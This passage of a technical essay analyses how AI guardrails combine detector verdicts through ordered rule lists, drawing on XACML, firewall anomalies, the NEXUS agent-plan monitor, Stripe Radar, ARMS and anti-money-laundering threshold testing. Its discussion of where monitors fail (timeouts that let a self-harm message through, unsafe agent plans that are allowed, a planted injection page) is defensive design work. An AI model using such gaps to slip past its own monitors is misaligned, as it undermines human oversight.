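Swapping two neighbouring rules changes the verdict only for inputs that reach the pair and meet both conditions, and only if the rules lead to different actions. Swapping the injection and weapons rules never changes a verdict, though it can change the name in the log. Moving the private-data rule to the top would cause x4 to be redacted, even with no change to a detector or threshold.

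### Deny overrides, permit overrides and first applicable

Designers of access-control systems face a similar problem when several rules apply to one request to open a file or use a program. XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard for such rules from the industry body OASIS. A rule in XACML 3.0 can permit a request, deny it, not apply, or return an error, and the standard defines several algorithms for combining the results.

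Suppose the example service lowers all its thresholds to 0.5, so that three detectors fire on the moderators' handbook, x3. It also adds a rule that permits any document from its own training library, where the handbook is kept. The main algorithms would treat the handbook as follows:

| Algorithm | How it resolves a conflict | Verdict on the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Any denial wins | block |
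| Permit overrides | Any permission wins | allow |
| First applicable | The first rule that applies wins | allow if the library rule comes first, otherwise block |

Permit overrides makes exceptions easy to write, but it would also let x4 through if an attacker planted that page in the library. The example list is ordered from the most severe action to the least, so it gives the same verdicts as always choosing the most severe action among the matching rules. The verdicts may no longer match once someone inserts a mild rule above a stricter one that can match the same input.

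The algorithms also handle faults differently. If the self-harm detector times out on x4, first applicable stops at the self-harm rule and returns an error, while deny overrides still denies the page because the injection rule denies it. Another XACML algorithm, "permit unless deny", never returns an error, because it treats every result except a denial as permission. If the self-harm detector timed out on x2, that algorithm would allow the message urging self-injury. "Deny unless permit" is the fail-closed alternative.

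An XACML rule can carry an *obligation*, an action that must accompany the decision, such as showing a helpline. The basic deny-overrides algorithm lets software process the rules in any order and stop at the first denial. OASIS warns that the resulting set of obligations is not deterministic. If a message sets off both the self-harm and weapons detectors, the service always blocks it but may or may not show the helpline. The rule named in the log could also vary. An ordered version avoids this by processing the rules in the order listed. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps both versions and repeats the warning.

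### What a list can express

Computer scientists study rule lists as *decision lists*, which Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined as a sequence of pairs:

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

The list's output for an input x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) = 1. The last condition is always true, so every input gets an output. In Rivest's version, the outputs are 0 or 1, and each condition joins up to k yes-or-no tests with "and". A test can require that something is absent. Rivest suggests reading the early items as exceptions and the later ones as the general pattern.

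Rivest proved that such lists can express everything that a decision tree of depth k can, and more. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false step in one of Rivest's proofs but proved a stronger theorem that implies the original result.

A list can therefore reproduce a vote, but it may be long. A 2-of-4 vote becomes six rules, one for each pair of detectors. A 6-of-10 vote written the same way takes 210.

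Rivest also gave an efficient procedure for building a list that fits a set of labelled examples, if such a list exists. Learning the rules one at a time is harder because the list's accuracy depends on how its rules overlap, so a rule learned alone can only be judged together with the others. Segal and Etzioni (1994) call this the rule overlap problem in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*. Hand-written rules have the same problem. For example, the private-data rule matches x4 when tested alone, but it decides none of the six inputs within the list.

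### Faults in ordered lists, and how to find them

Network firewalls have used ordered lists of rules for decades. A typical firewall compares each packet with its rules from the top and applies the first match. Yuan, Mai and colleagues, in *FIREMAN*, give a two-rule example of how this goes wrong. The first rule accepts all outgoing connections from a company's network. For part of that network, the second rule blocks a port used by the MyDoom.A worm. The second rule is correct on its own, but it never takes effect because the first has already accepted the traffic.

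Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, define five kinds of anomaly within a single firewall. Each has a counterpart in a list of safety rules:

| Anomaly | Definition | Example in a safety list |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with a different action matches everything that this rule matches, so this rule never acts | "Weapons score of 0.9 or more: send to a specialist", below "weapons score of 0.8 or more: block" |
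| Correlation | Two rules with different actions each match some, but not all, of what the other matches | The injection and private-data rules, which both match x4 |
| Generalisation | A later rule matches everything that an earlier rule matches, and more, with a different action | "Weapons detector fires: block", below an exception that sends police trainers' messages to review |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change no verdict | "Injection score of 0.9 or more: block", directly below "injection score of 0.8 or more: block" |
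| Irrelevance | The rule cannot match anything that passes through the system | A rule about images in a service that accepts only text |

Al-Shaer and colleagues classify shadowing as an error, but correlation and generalisation only as warnings, because administrators often write exceptions on purpose. Such overlaps still make a list fragile because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, deleting an earlier rule changes the outcome for some of the packets that a later rule also matches.

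To find these anomalies automatically, Al-Shaer and colleagues arrange the rules in a tree. Each level represents one field of a rule, such as the sender's address, and each branch represents a value of that field. Two rules whose paths coincide can match the same packet, so the software compares which packets they match and what they do with them, then identifies the type of anomaly. The administrator has to correct it.

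They also asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy. The lists for a single firewall averaged 40 rules. Anomalies made up about 8% of the experts' rules, 13% of the intermediate administrators' and 27% of the beginners'. With three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures rose to 18%, 26% and 39%. Some of the anomalies may have been deliberate or harmless, but the experts' results suggest that careful reading isn't enough.

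Comparing rules in pairs misses some faults. Suppose one rule blocks weapons content in users' messages, a second blocks it in the AI's replies, and a third sends weapons content anywhere to review. Neither of the first two rules shadows the third by itself, but together they do. FIREMAN finds such cases by treating the whole list as a small program and analysing its behaviour on every possible packet. A compact representation lets it do this without testing packets one by one.

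A list of safety rules is usually easier to check than a firewall. Each of the example service's four detectors either fires or doesn't, so there are only 16 possible patterns:

| Rule | Patterns it matches | Patterns it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1, self-harm | 8 | 8 |
| 2, prompt injection | 8 | 4 |
| 3, weapons | 8 | 2 |
| 4, private data | 8 | 1 |
| 5, otherwise allow | 16 | 1 |

Every rule decides at least one pattern, so none is shadowed, but higher rules mask the private-data rule in seven of its eight patterns. Ten detectors can produce 1,024 patterns, few enough for software to check them all whenever someone edits the list. The same check can compare the old and new lists and report every pattern whose verdict changes. It cannot show how common each pattern is, which requires counts from real traffic. For example, if nearly every message with private data also set off the injection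 detector, the private-data rule would hardly ever decide the verdict.

### NEXUS: named violations and a learned score

Some rule lists include a learned score among their conditions. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The plan is a series of actions, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network. Nine rules and a scan of each action's details check for violations, such as a missing permission or an exposed password, and grade them as low, medium, high or critical.

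Separately, a logistic regression estimates the risk that the plan is unsafe, using nine features that include its length, its cost and whether any step is irreversible. The system then goes through seven lines and applies the first that matches:

| Line | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or more critical violations | block |
| 2 | One critical violation, and risk score of at least 0.75 | block |
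| 3 | One critical violation, and risk score below 0.75 | ask the user to confirm |
| 4 | Any high-severity violation | ask the user to confirm |
| 5 | Any medium-severity violation | return the plan for revision |
| 6 | Risk score of at least 0.70 | ask the user to confirm |
| 7 | Anything else | allow |

The main test used 128 synthetic plans, 103 of them unsafe. The system chose the correct action out of four in 36.7% of cases with rules alone and in 64.1% when the risk score was added. The improvement comes from 35 plans that the full system correctly blocked, where the rules alone would have requested confirmation.

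That comparison doesn't show that the service needs a learned score. A simpler rule that blocked any plan with a critical violation would have stopped the same 35 plans, though it might also have blocked some that only needed confirmation. Hossain and colleagues did not test this rule.

The system caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans (94.2%) at every pair of score thresholds tested. The order of the lines partly explains this. Changing the threshold in lines 2 and 3 only moves plans between blocking and confirmation, and both count as caught. Lowering the threshold in line 6 could have caught more plans but made no difference here. The paper attributes the constant rate to violations turning up in every unsafe plan. That can't be right, because the system allowed six unsafe plans, and the paper's error analysis found weak or absent rule signals in those six.

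Moving plans from blocking to confirmation may well matter in practice, although Hossain and colleagues conclude that operators can adjust the thresholds without reducing safety. They count a plan sent for confirmation as caught even if a hurried user would approve it. Their test plans also came from the same nine templates as the training data. On 200 harder cases, written without reference to the rules' vocabulary, the system chose the right action 43.5% of the time. It never asked for a revision, although that was the right response to 40 of the plans.

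The stronger of the paper's two claims about attribution is that every block or revision "is traceable to a named rule rather than a model output". Line 2 contradicts this. If a plan contains one critical violation, the system blocks it at a risk score of 0.76 but asks the user to confirm at 0.74. The block depends on both the violation and the score, so the violation's name alone doesn't explain it. In the main test, this was true of all 35 plans that the score moved from confirmation to blocking. Line 6 departs further from the claim, because it can act on the score when there is no violation.

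The weaker claim is that every decision traces to a named rule, a finding in the details of an action, or a score that crossed a threshold. This is accurate, but explaining why the score crossed the threshold still requires the methods described for logistic combiners, including a choice of baseline. The system's listed output fields include the action, the violations and the score, but not the thresholds, which an auditor would need to replay line 2.

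Because of the order of lines 5 and 6, finding another problem in a plan can lead to a milder response. A plan with no violations and a risk score of 0.90 goes to the user for confirmation. If the system also finds a medium-severity violation in that plan, it returns the plan for revision instead, which the paper's cost scale ranks below confirmation. An automatic check of the list would report the overlap between the two lines as a correlation.

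Even so, the list limits what the score can do. A low risk score cannot prevent a block when a plan has two critical violations, or get a plan allowed when it has even one medium-severity violation. In a weighted sum, a low enough score could do both.

### How guardrail products order or merge their checks

Products differ in whether a check ends the process or passes the input on. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* sets out a fixed order for the data company's guardrails. Before the main model runs, the checks are:

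1. A filter for keywords and text patterns.
2. A tool that hides personal data.
3. The customer's own checks.
4. A judge that looks for injected instructions in the results of tools, such as a web search.
5. A judge that analyses the user's request.

After the model answers, the system hides personal data again, runs the customer's checks, and sends any tool calls to one judge and text replies to another.

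This is an order of execution, which has different effects from an order of priority. Hiding personal data doesn't decide the verdict, so a page like x4 could have its card numbers hidden at the second step and still reach the injection judge at the fourth. The injection check therefore no longer masks the private-data check. However, later judges may receive text altered by an earlier step, so replaying one of them requires the altered text as well as the original. The judge for text replies also skips raw tool calls, and the record should mark that check as not run rather than clean.

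In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide updated in August 2026 by the workflow software company Temporal, a language model first classifies a message as safe, needing review, or to be blocked. Fixed rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match can only raise the verdict to a block, so in effect any block wins, as in deny overrides.

In one example, the model classifies a promotional message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The log records the model's verdict and reasoning along with the rule's name, so the override is easy to trace.

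The record is less complete when the model blocks a message, because the sample code then returns the verdict without checking the fixed rules. If the message also contains an email address, the log lists only the model as the cause. If an engineer then corrected the model's mistake, the service would still block the message because of the address. Checking the rules every time would fix this and add very little computation, because the rules only search for patterns in text.

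Google's Model Armor appears to merge its filters without ranking them. Payment-fraud systems combine hand-written rules with a model's score.

### Objections to ordered rules

One objection is that the order of the rules builds in value judgements. Suppose someone asks how to make a weapon to injure themselves with, and both the weapons and self-harm detectors fire. With the example list, the system shows that person a helpline, but if the weapons rule were at the top, it would only block the message. Technical testing alone cannot determine which response is better.

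Other ways of combining classifiers require the same judgement. In a weighted sum, the weights encode it, and a policy team would have trouble finding it there, while anyone can read a list and dispute its order. A service can avoid some of these choices by separating actions that don't conflict. For example, it could show the helpline whenever the self-harm detector fires, regardless of which rule decides the block.

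A second objection is that rule lists grow, because each complaint or new kind of attack tends to add an exception. The results from the administrators in Al-Shaer and colleagues' study show how quickly anomalies accumulate. Automatic checks can find rules that never take effect, and a separate short list for each harm keeps most exceptions from affecting unrelated rules. But someone still has to review the list, because the checks use only the conditions as written and can't detect that two differently named detectors look for nearly the same thing, or that an old exception no longer has a purpose.

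The most serious technical objection is that a simple list never pools weak signals. A message that scored 0.79 on all four detectors would pass. As with sums and votes, this matters mainly when the detectors look for the same harm.

A rule's condition can combine several findings, however. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a classifier to recognise small elements of behaviour in a language model's internal activity, such as making a threat or directing someone to click a link. They then write rules that combine these elements. Their rule for phishing (tricking people into giving up information or access) refuses a request if

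creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to grant access OR asking for personal information)

None of these elements is alarming alone, since many ordinary emails ask people to click a link. An operator can change the rule without retraining the classifier, and organisations can share rules, as security teams already do with rules for detecting malicious software. When the rule fires, the system can record which elements satisfied it. If the text asks the reader both to click and to give personal information, removing just one of those requests would not stop the rule from firing, but removing "creating content" would.

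Combined conditions can miss weak signals, because someone has to think of each combination and write it down. When several detectors look for the same harm, a service can group them as suggested earlier and treat each group's combined result as one detector in the list.

The service can catch near misses from a single detector without pooling scores. It could add a rule just before the last one that sends any message with a self-harm score of at least 0.6 to review. That rule would catch x5, which scored 0.70, but not the handbook, which scored 0.50. In that position, the rule could change the verdict only on messages that the service would otherwise have allowed.

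## How payment-fraud teams combine rules with a risk score

Fraud teams at payment companies use a design much like the rule lists in the previous section. A model first estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, but this score affects the decision only when a rule uses it. The rules are prioritised and also use other facts, such as the amount and the card's country, to accept the payment, decline it, or raise an alert so that an analyst can check it.

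Fraud teams constantly worry about mistaken blocks because fraud is rare. In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer at the payment company estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar, Stripe's fraud tool, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, a million payments include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 mistaken blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

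### Two ways to order the rules

Radar sorts rules by what they do. Stripe's *Rules reference* gives this order:

1. Request 3D Secure: ask the card's issuer to authenticate the customer. Radar still checks the remaining rules afterwards.
2. Allow: process the payment and stop checking.
3. Block: reject the payment and stop checking.
4. Review: charge the customer as usual, but put the payment in a queue for a person to examine.

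Allow rules therefore beat block rules, as in XACML's permit overrides. Stripe's example has five rules: allow payments under $10, allow US payments with normal risk, block high-risk payments, block payments over $1,000, and review payments with cards issued outside the US. They work out as follows:

| Payment | Rules whose conditions it meets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $5, high risk, foreign card | allow under $10, block high risk, review foreign cards | allow |
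| $1,500, in the US, normal risk | allow normal US payments, block over $1,000 | allow |
| $1,500, high risk, US card | both block rules | block |
| $200, elevated risk, foreign card | review foreign cards | review |

As in NEXUS, the name of the deciding rule doesn't fully explain the verdict on the $1,500 payment with normal risk. Risk scores run from 0 to 99, and by default 65 or more counts as elevated risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Radar allows the payment at a score of 64, but at 65 the allow rule no longer matches, so Radar blocks the payment for being over $1,000.

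Rules of the same type have no set order, which can change the recorded cause of a verdict but not the verdict itself. Rules that depend on the issuer's checks, such as whether the card's security code is correct, run after the others, and Stripe warns that this may affect which rule blocks a payment.

Radar treats any comparison with a missing value as false, even a negative one, so the rule "review if the email domain is not definitelysafe.com" doesn't match a payment with no email address. To fail closed, an AI service that handled detector timeouts this way would need an explicit rule for missing scores. Radar has a function for writing such rules. If Radar's own risk evaluation fails, Stripe's sample record shows the payment as authorised with an "unknown" risk level, so it goes through but an auditor can see the fault.

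MaxMind, which sells a fraud-scoring service called minFraud, lets customers rank their own rules. Each rule has a priority number, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. In the example in MaxMind's *How to prioritize custom rules*, one rule sends orders to review if the risk score of the buyer's internet address is above 20, and another approves all orders from a trusted affiliate. The affiliate rule must come first for all of the affiliate's orders to be approved; otherwise, those with an address score above 20 go to review. Moving a rule also renumbers the rules around it, so after an edit, a log that identified rules only by position would no longer show which rule made each earlier decision.

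Some products let rules change the score instead. Adyen's *Custom risk rules* (2026) describes rules that can influence a transaction's risk score, as well as rules that send the transaction to a person. A rule that only changes the score has the same attribution problems as any weighted sum.

### Testing an allow rule on past payments

An allow rule in Stripe's Radar overrides every block rule and Radar's own risk assessment. Merchants must contact Stripe before they can write one, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. The guide gives the example of a business whose UK customers are usually, but not always, honest. A rule that allows every payment from a UK IP address would also let through the payments that Radar rates as most risky, so Stripe recommends adding a condition that the risk level is not "highest".

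Exceptions are more dangerous when several parties can write them. On a marketplace, both the platform and its sellers may have Radar rules. If Radar merges these into a single set, a seller's allow rule overrides the platform's block rule, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. The platform can avoid this by keeping control of all the rules. An AI service must likewise choose whether to let business customers add exceptions that override its blocks or to keep control of all the rules itself.

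Before a merchant adds a rule, Stripe's Radar searches the previous six months for payments that would have matched it. It sorts them into disputed, refunded, blocked or failed, and successful payments. For an allow rule, Stripe also shows "overrides", the payments that Radar blocks now but would allow under the proposed rule.

Suppose the UK rule matches 10,000 past payments. Of these, 9,600 succeeded, 50 led to disputes, 50 ended in refunds, and Radar blocked 300. The rule would change the verdict only on the 300 blocked payments, because Radar accepted the other 9,700 without it. The low dispute rate among accepted payments, about 0.5%, therefore doesn't show that the rule is safe. If 200 of the blocked payments were fraudulent, the rule would raise the number of frauds from 50 to 250. Stripe points out that nobody can know how many blocked payments would have been fraudulent, so the merchant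 has to look through them.

A merchant can also try a rule on live payments. At a "traffic allocation" of 0%, Radar reports what the rule would have done without acting on it. At 5%, a block rule stops 5% of the payments that match it, and repeated attempts at the same transaction get the same result. During such a trial, two payments with identical facts can get different verdicts, so the record has to show whether the rule was active for each. MaxMind's *Use custom rules and dispositions* describes a simpler version, in which a new rule can label transactions "test" without triggering the merchant's usual actions.

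Once a block rule is running, Stripe estimates its false-positive rate from the AI risk scores of the payments the rule blocks. This estimate is too high for a rule that catches fraud the model misses, because the model gives those payments low scores and the estimate then counts many of them as legitimate. An AI service would make the same mistake if it judged a new detector by how often an existing one agreed with it.

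Radar keeps a history of who changed each rule and what its condition was before and after, but merchants can see only the past 180 days. Anyone who may have to explain older decisions needs a separate copy.

### From one cut-off to several risk controls

Radar's main defence used to be a default rule that blocked any payment with a "highest" risk level, which by default meant a score of 75 or more. Stripe is now retiring that rule in favour of *risk controls*, each with its own model and threshold. Three of them block card payments for different predicted outcomes:

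| Control | What its model predicts |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent card payments | Fraud of any kind, even if nobody reports it |
| Fraudulent dispute | The cardholder will dispute the payment as fraudulent |
| Early fraud warning | The payment will trigger a fraud warning |

Stripe's reasons for using specialised models are mainly commercial. According to Stripe's account of its risk outcomes, these models can better balance reducing fraud against accepting payments. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* adds that they help businesses control how much risk they take. Separate predictions also let businesses respond differently to each risk. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch suggests refunding a payment likely to trigger a warning and gathering evidence if a dispute is likely. Stripe particularly recommends the warning control to businesses in card networks' monitoring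 programmes, some of which count these warnings.

Separate controls also make decisions easier to attribute, though this is not among the stated reasons for using them. If only the dispute model blocks a payment, an engineer knows which model and threshold to examine. This helps less when the models predict nearly the same thing. A payment likely to cause a dispute is often likely to cause a warning too, so either control alone may be enough to block it.

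Having separate thresholds also doesn't mean that merchants tune them separately. A merchant normally chooses one of three settings, from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue", which changes several thresholds at once. Stripe documents a custom threshold only for the dispute control. Another control temporarily blocks more payments when Stripe detects an attack, then returns to its usual threshold, so a score that leads to a block during an attack can lead to an acceptance afterwards.

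The new scores also weaken the recommended safeguard for allow rules. Radar's payment page shows an overall risk level based on the highest of the dispute, warning and older risk scores. But in a rule, the condition "risk level" refers only to the older score. As documented, an allow rule with the safeguard could let through a payment that the page labels "highest" if a newer model rates it that way but the older one doesn't. To cover all the models, a merchant has to name the newer scores in the rule as well.

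### How ARMS chooses which rules to keep

Rules become less effective as fraudsters change their methods. A rule that once caught fraud may now flag only honest customers, but removing it can affect decisions made by other rules in the list. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai to decide which rules to switch off.

ARMS starts with a table of past payments, R, with a row for each payment and a column for each rule. The cell Rᵢⱼ holds the priority of rule j if that rule fired on payment i, and −1 if it did not. Each priority belongs to one action: accept, alert or decline. The verdict is

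verdict on payment i = a(maxⱼ Rᵢⱼ)

where a converts a priority into its action, and the maximum covers only the rules that are switched on. If no rule fires, the default in one of the paper's datasets is to accept. Because the table includes rules that fired but did not decide the verdict, ARMS can calculate what any smaller set of rules would have done.

Discarding the rules that are least often right can remove a useful one, because higher-priority rules may already decide many of the payments it flags. Suppose a decline rule fires on 1,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, so only 10% of its flags are correct. A higher-priority rule that accepts known customers covers 880 of those payments, including 5 frauds. The decline rule decides only the remaining 120, of which 95 are fraudulent, so 79% of its actual decisions are correct. If an engineer removed the rule for known customers,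 the decline rule would decide all 1,000 payments and reject another 875 honest ones.

A redundant rule looks better when evaluated alone than it is within the system. Aparício and colleagues credit 1999 work on telephone fraud by Rosset and others with stressing that rules should be chosen for how well they perform as a set, rather than individually.

Blacklists make the rules depend on one another over time. When an *updater* rule fires, it adds the payment's email address, card or user to a blacklist. *Checker* rules then decline later payments that contain a blacklisted item. If ARMS switches off an updater, some later payments would no longer trigger a checker. ARMS therefore processes the payments in order, tracks which updaters blacklisted each item, and cancels a checker's match if it relied only on items blacklisted by switched-off updaters. A log entry reading "blacklisted card"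 would identify only the checker, not the earlier payment that led to the blacklisting. The same problem arises when an AI service restricts an account because of a previously flagged message.

Testing every subset of rules is impossible, since even 77 rules have more than 10²² subsets. ARMS offers three shortcuts:

- Random search switches off a random share of the rules many times and keeps the best result.
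- Greedy expansion starts with every rule off and repeatedly adds the one that helps most.
- Genetic programming starts with many random sets of rules, keeps the best few, and mixes them to make new sets. For each rule, a new set copies the setting of one of its two "parents", with occasional random changes.

Greedy expansion can miss good combinations. If one rule catches 70% of fraud on its own, greedy expansion picks it first, even when two weaker rules would catch more together and neither combines well with the first.

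A user defines what counts as best. Aparício and colleagues used different goals for two online merchants:

| | Merchant D1 | Merchant D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | nearly 200 | 77, rising to 90 |
| Blacklists | no | yes |
| Goal | fewer rules and fewer alerts | more fraud caught and, with less weight, fewer rules |
| Limit | catch at least 95% as much fraud as before | no more false positives than before |
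| Share of rules kept | about 50% | about 20% |

The paper describes both systems as maintaining their original performance, but for D1 this description allows a loss of up to 5% of the fraud previously caught. Anyone reusing the formula for D2 should check its sign, because the penalty for exceeding the false-positive limit, as printed, shrinks as the excess grows.

Aparício and colleagues divided six months of transactions into four overlapping three-month periods. They used the first month of each period to search for rules, the second to choose settings and the third to test the result. For D1, genetic programming and greedy expansion both beat random search. For D2, greedy expansion exceeded the false-positive limit in two of the four periods, but random search did about as well as genetic programming, which suggests that many different subsets of D2's rules would have worked.

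Which rules were removed also varied with the period, especially for D2. The overlap between two periods (the number of rules removed in both, divided by the number removed in either) was 0.57 to 0.79 for D2 and 0.82 to 0.95 for D1. D2's rules changed during the study, which explains some of the difference. Changing the rules' priorities brought no gain for either merchant, so the savings came from switching rules off.

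A test on invented data shows how much harm accept rules can do. The original 98 rules caught 13.1% of fraud. After greedy expansion switched off 34 of them and kept the priorities of the rest, the remaining rules caught 54.4%, although alerts more than doubled. Removing accept rules must have caused this rise, because removing an alert or decline rule never causes another payment to be flagged. The example is extreme, however, because the accept rules were wrong about a quarter of the time on average, in data where only 5% of payments were fraudulent.

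The method has a drawback for safety rules, because it penalizes every active rule and rewards only fraud caught in the sample. A rule against a rare but catastrophic request might not fire in three months, and the search would then remove it. ARMS can treat some rules as mandatory, and an AI service would have to do the same with the rules against its rarest and most serious harms. Aparício and colleagues also tested the reduced rule sets only on past payments, so they could not observe whether fraudsters would exploit the gaps left by the removed rules.

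Two earlier methods in their review make different assumptions about how rules combine. Duman and Ozcelik (2011) gave each rule a weight and added the weights to get a fraud score. They then used a genetic algorithm and a related search method to tune 43 rules and other settings on about 250,000 transactions. The best result raised savings by 212% but also raised false positives by 67%. After manual tuning, they settled for a 189% increase in savings and a 35% increase in false positives.

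Gianini and colleagues (2020) used Shapley values to rank 51 rules by their contribution to the whole system's performance, not to a single verdict. Thirty of the rules were enough to maintain the original F1. Selecting the top-ranked rules directly worked as well as adding them one at a time. Their method doesn't handle priorities, different actions or blacklists, so it would miss the kinds of dependence that ARMS was built to track.

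### Sampling just above and just below a threshold

Banks also monitor transactions for money laundering, using scenarios such as "many cash deposits just under the reporting limit". Each scenario has thresholds, and a match raises an alert for an investigator. To check a threshold, banks use *above-the-line and below-the-line testing*, which compares the current setting with one slightly higher and one slightly lower, as the software vendor Abrigo explains. For a single scenario, it works roughly like this:

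1. Take a sample of alerts just above the threshold and count how many investigators found suspicious.
2. Take a sample of cases just below it, which raised no alert, and ask investigators to examine them as if they had.
3. If the lower sample contains many suspicious cases, consider lowering the threshold. If the upper sample contains almost none, consider raising it.

Suppose 2,000 cases a year fall just below the line, and investigators find 8 suspicious ones in a random sample of 100. The bank is probably missing about 160 a year in that band. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 60 missed cases a year.

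U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its software could raise instead of hiring enough people to investigate them. From 2007 to April 2012, staff sampled cases that fell below the cutoff for an alert and found a significant amount of suspicious activity, according to the law firm Steptoe. The bank kept the limit and ended the testing. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, later penalised the bank and said the limit had left thousands of suspicious transactions uninvestigated. A cap on alerts also makes decisions harder to attribute than a threshold does, because whether a case raises an alert may depend on how many other cases there are.

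US supervisors expect banks to justify their thresholds in writing. The manual for bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, sets out several expectations:

- Management should document the thresholds and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks.
- The bank should review new settings before using them and test them periodically afterwards.
- The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes.
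- Someone independent should validate the system's method and effectiveness.

A New York regulation (Justia) goes further in some respects. It requires testing before and after a system goes live, documentation of the assumptions behind each scenario, and controls that ensure changes are reported and audited. In its guidance for financial institutions, the United Arab Emirates' central bank sets out similar expectations and expects a review at least once a year (CBUAE).

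The wider US guidance on statistical models changed in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering systems, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the Fed's version of that statement. The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so basic alert thresholds may no longer need full model reviews, as the consultancy Stout points out. Under the examiners' manual, banks are still expected to document and test their thresholds, whether or not the thresholds count as models. The new guidance isn't enforceable and leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it sets no standard for AI guardrails.

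### Where the comparison with AI guardrails holds

An AI service with trusted customers will want exceptions, and an exception placed above its block rules has the same effect as one of Radar's allow rules. If the service stored the outputs of all its detectors, it can also test a proposed rule on past messages and list every verdict that would change.

Fraud teams and guardrail operators differ mainly in how they learn about their mistakes. A cardholder who notices a fraudulent payment can dispute it, and the bank may reverse it in a *chargeback*. Fraud teams learn from chargebacks, after a delay, which accepted payments were bad. Most guardrails have no equivalent. Users often have reason to complain when a harmless question is blocked, but not when they ask for bomb instructions and get them. A service that tuned its thresholds on complaints alone would therefore keep making its detectors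 more lenient.

Fraud labels are incomplete. At merchant D1, the system automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as there were confirmed frauds, and nobody verified most of those declines. Aparício and colleagues excluded those payments when searching for rules, because treating them as fraud would have taught the system to repeat its own decisions. Stripe deliberately alters the reported risk score on a small share of payments to measure how well its models work. A recorded score may therefore differ from the model's actual output, which matters to anyone replaying the decision.

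Guardrail operators can get labels for blocked messages without letting any of them through, because a reviewer can often tell from a message and the AI's reply whether they are harmful. Payments are harder to label because whether one is fraudulent depends on whether the cardholder agreed to it, which the payment data doesn't show. Below-the-line sampling also suits guardrails, because it relies on reviewers' judgement instead of chargebacks. For very rare harms, though, a sample of 100 messages will usually contain no harmful ones, so the service needs much larger samples or test messages written for the purpose.

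Mistakes also differ in how easily a company can undo them. A merchant using Radar can charge a customer before reviewing the payment, because the merchant can still refund it. An AI service cannot take back instructions that a user has already read, so when it sends dangerous content to review, it has to hold the reply until someone has checked it.

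## Changing one detector's threshold

The example service misses x5, the veiled request for self-harm methods, because the self-harm detector returned 0.70, below its threshold of 0.8. Suppose an engineer has to catch this message while changing as little else as possible. The table shows the obvious change under each combiner. The stacking row uses the first of the two fitted models described earlier.

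| Combiner | Change | x5 | Other verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | self-harm threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 | blocked | none |
| Rule list | self-harm threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 | blocked, with helpline | none |
| Average | shared cut-off from 0.26 to 0.22 | blocked | harmless x6 is blocked too |
| Stacking | shared cut-off from 0.20 to 0.14 | blocked | harmless x6 is blocked too |
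| 2-of-4 vote | self-harm threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 | still allowed | none |

When the verdict uses the average score, no cut-off can flag x5 without also flagging the knife question, x6. The average is 0.225 for x5 and 0.25 for x6, even though the self-harm detector gave x6 only 0.20. This is an example of *coupling*, where a change meant for one detector alters verdicts on inputs unrelated to that detector.

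Adjusting the self-harm weight doesn't solve the problem. If the other weights stay at 0.25 and the cut-off at 0.26, x5 and x6 both reach the cut-off once the self-harm weight is 0.30. The engineer could lower the other three weights to 0.23 and set the self-harm weight to 0.31, so that all four still add up to 1. That blocks x5 and allows x6, but the total for the bomb request, x1, falls to 0.2455 and the service lets it through.

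Under 2-of-4 voting, x5 gets only one vote at the new threshold, and even a threshold of zero would not add a second. The engineer could require one vote instead of two, but that would change the verdict on every message with exactly one vote.

### The threshold slice

The *threshold slice* of a change is the set of inputs whose score from the detector lies between its old and new thresholds. When the self-harm threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the slice contains every input with a self-harm score of at least 0.65 but below 0.80. Of the six examples, only x5 is in this slice.

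If a combiner is fixed and reads only whether each detector fired, changing one threshold can alter verdicts only inside that detector's slice. To prove this, write the verdict as

verdict = g(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ), where fᵢ = 1 if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ and 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is the score from detector i, tᵢ is its threshold and g is the combiner. Lowering one threshold, tⱼ, from a to b can change detector j's output, fⱼ, only for inputs in the slice b ≤ sⱼ < a. Detector j fires at both settings if sⱼ ≥ a and at neither if sⱼ < b. The other detectors' scores and thresholds stay the same, so their outputs do too. For any input outside the slice, g therefore receives the same values and returns the same verdict. Raising a threshold reverses the roles of a and b.

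The proof covers "any fires", votes and rule lists. It also covers a trained model if its inputs are ones and zeros and nobody refits it. It applies to the NEXUS threshold sweep because its rule list checks only whether the risk score has reached a threshold.

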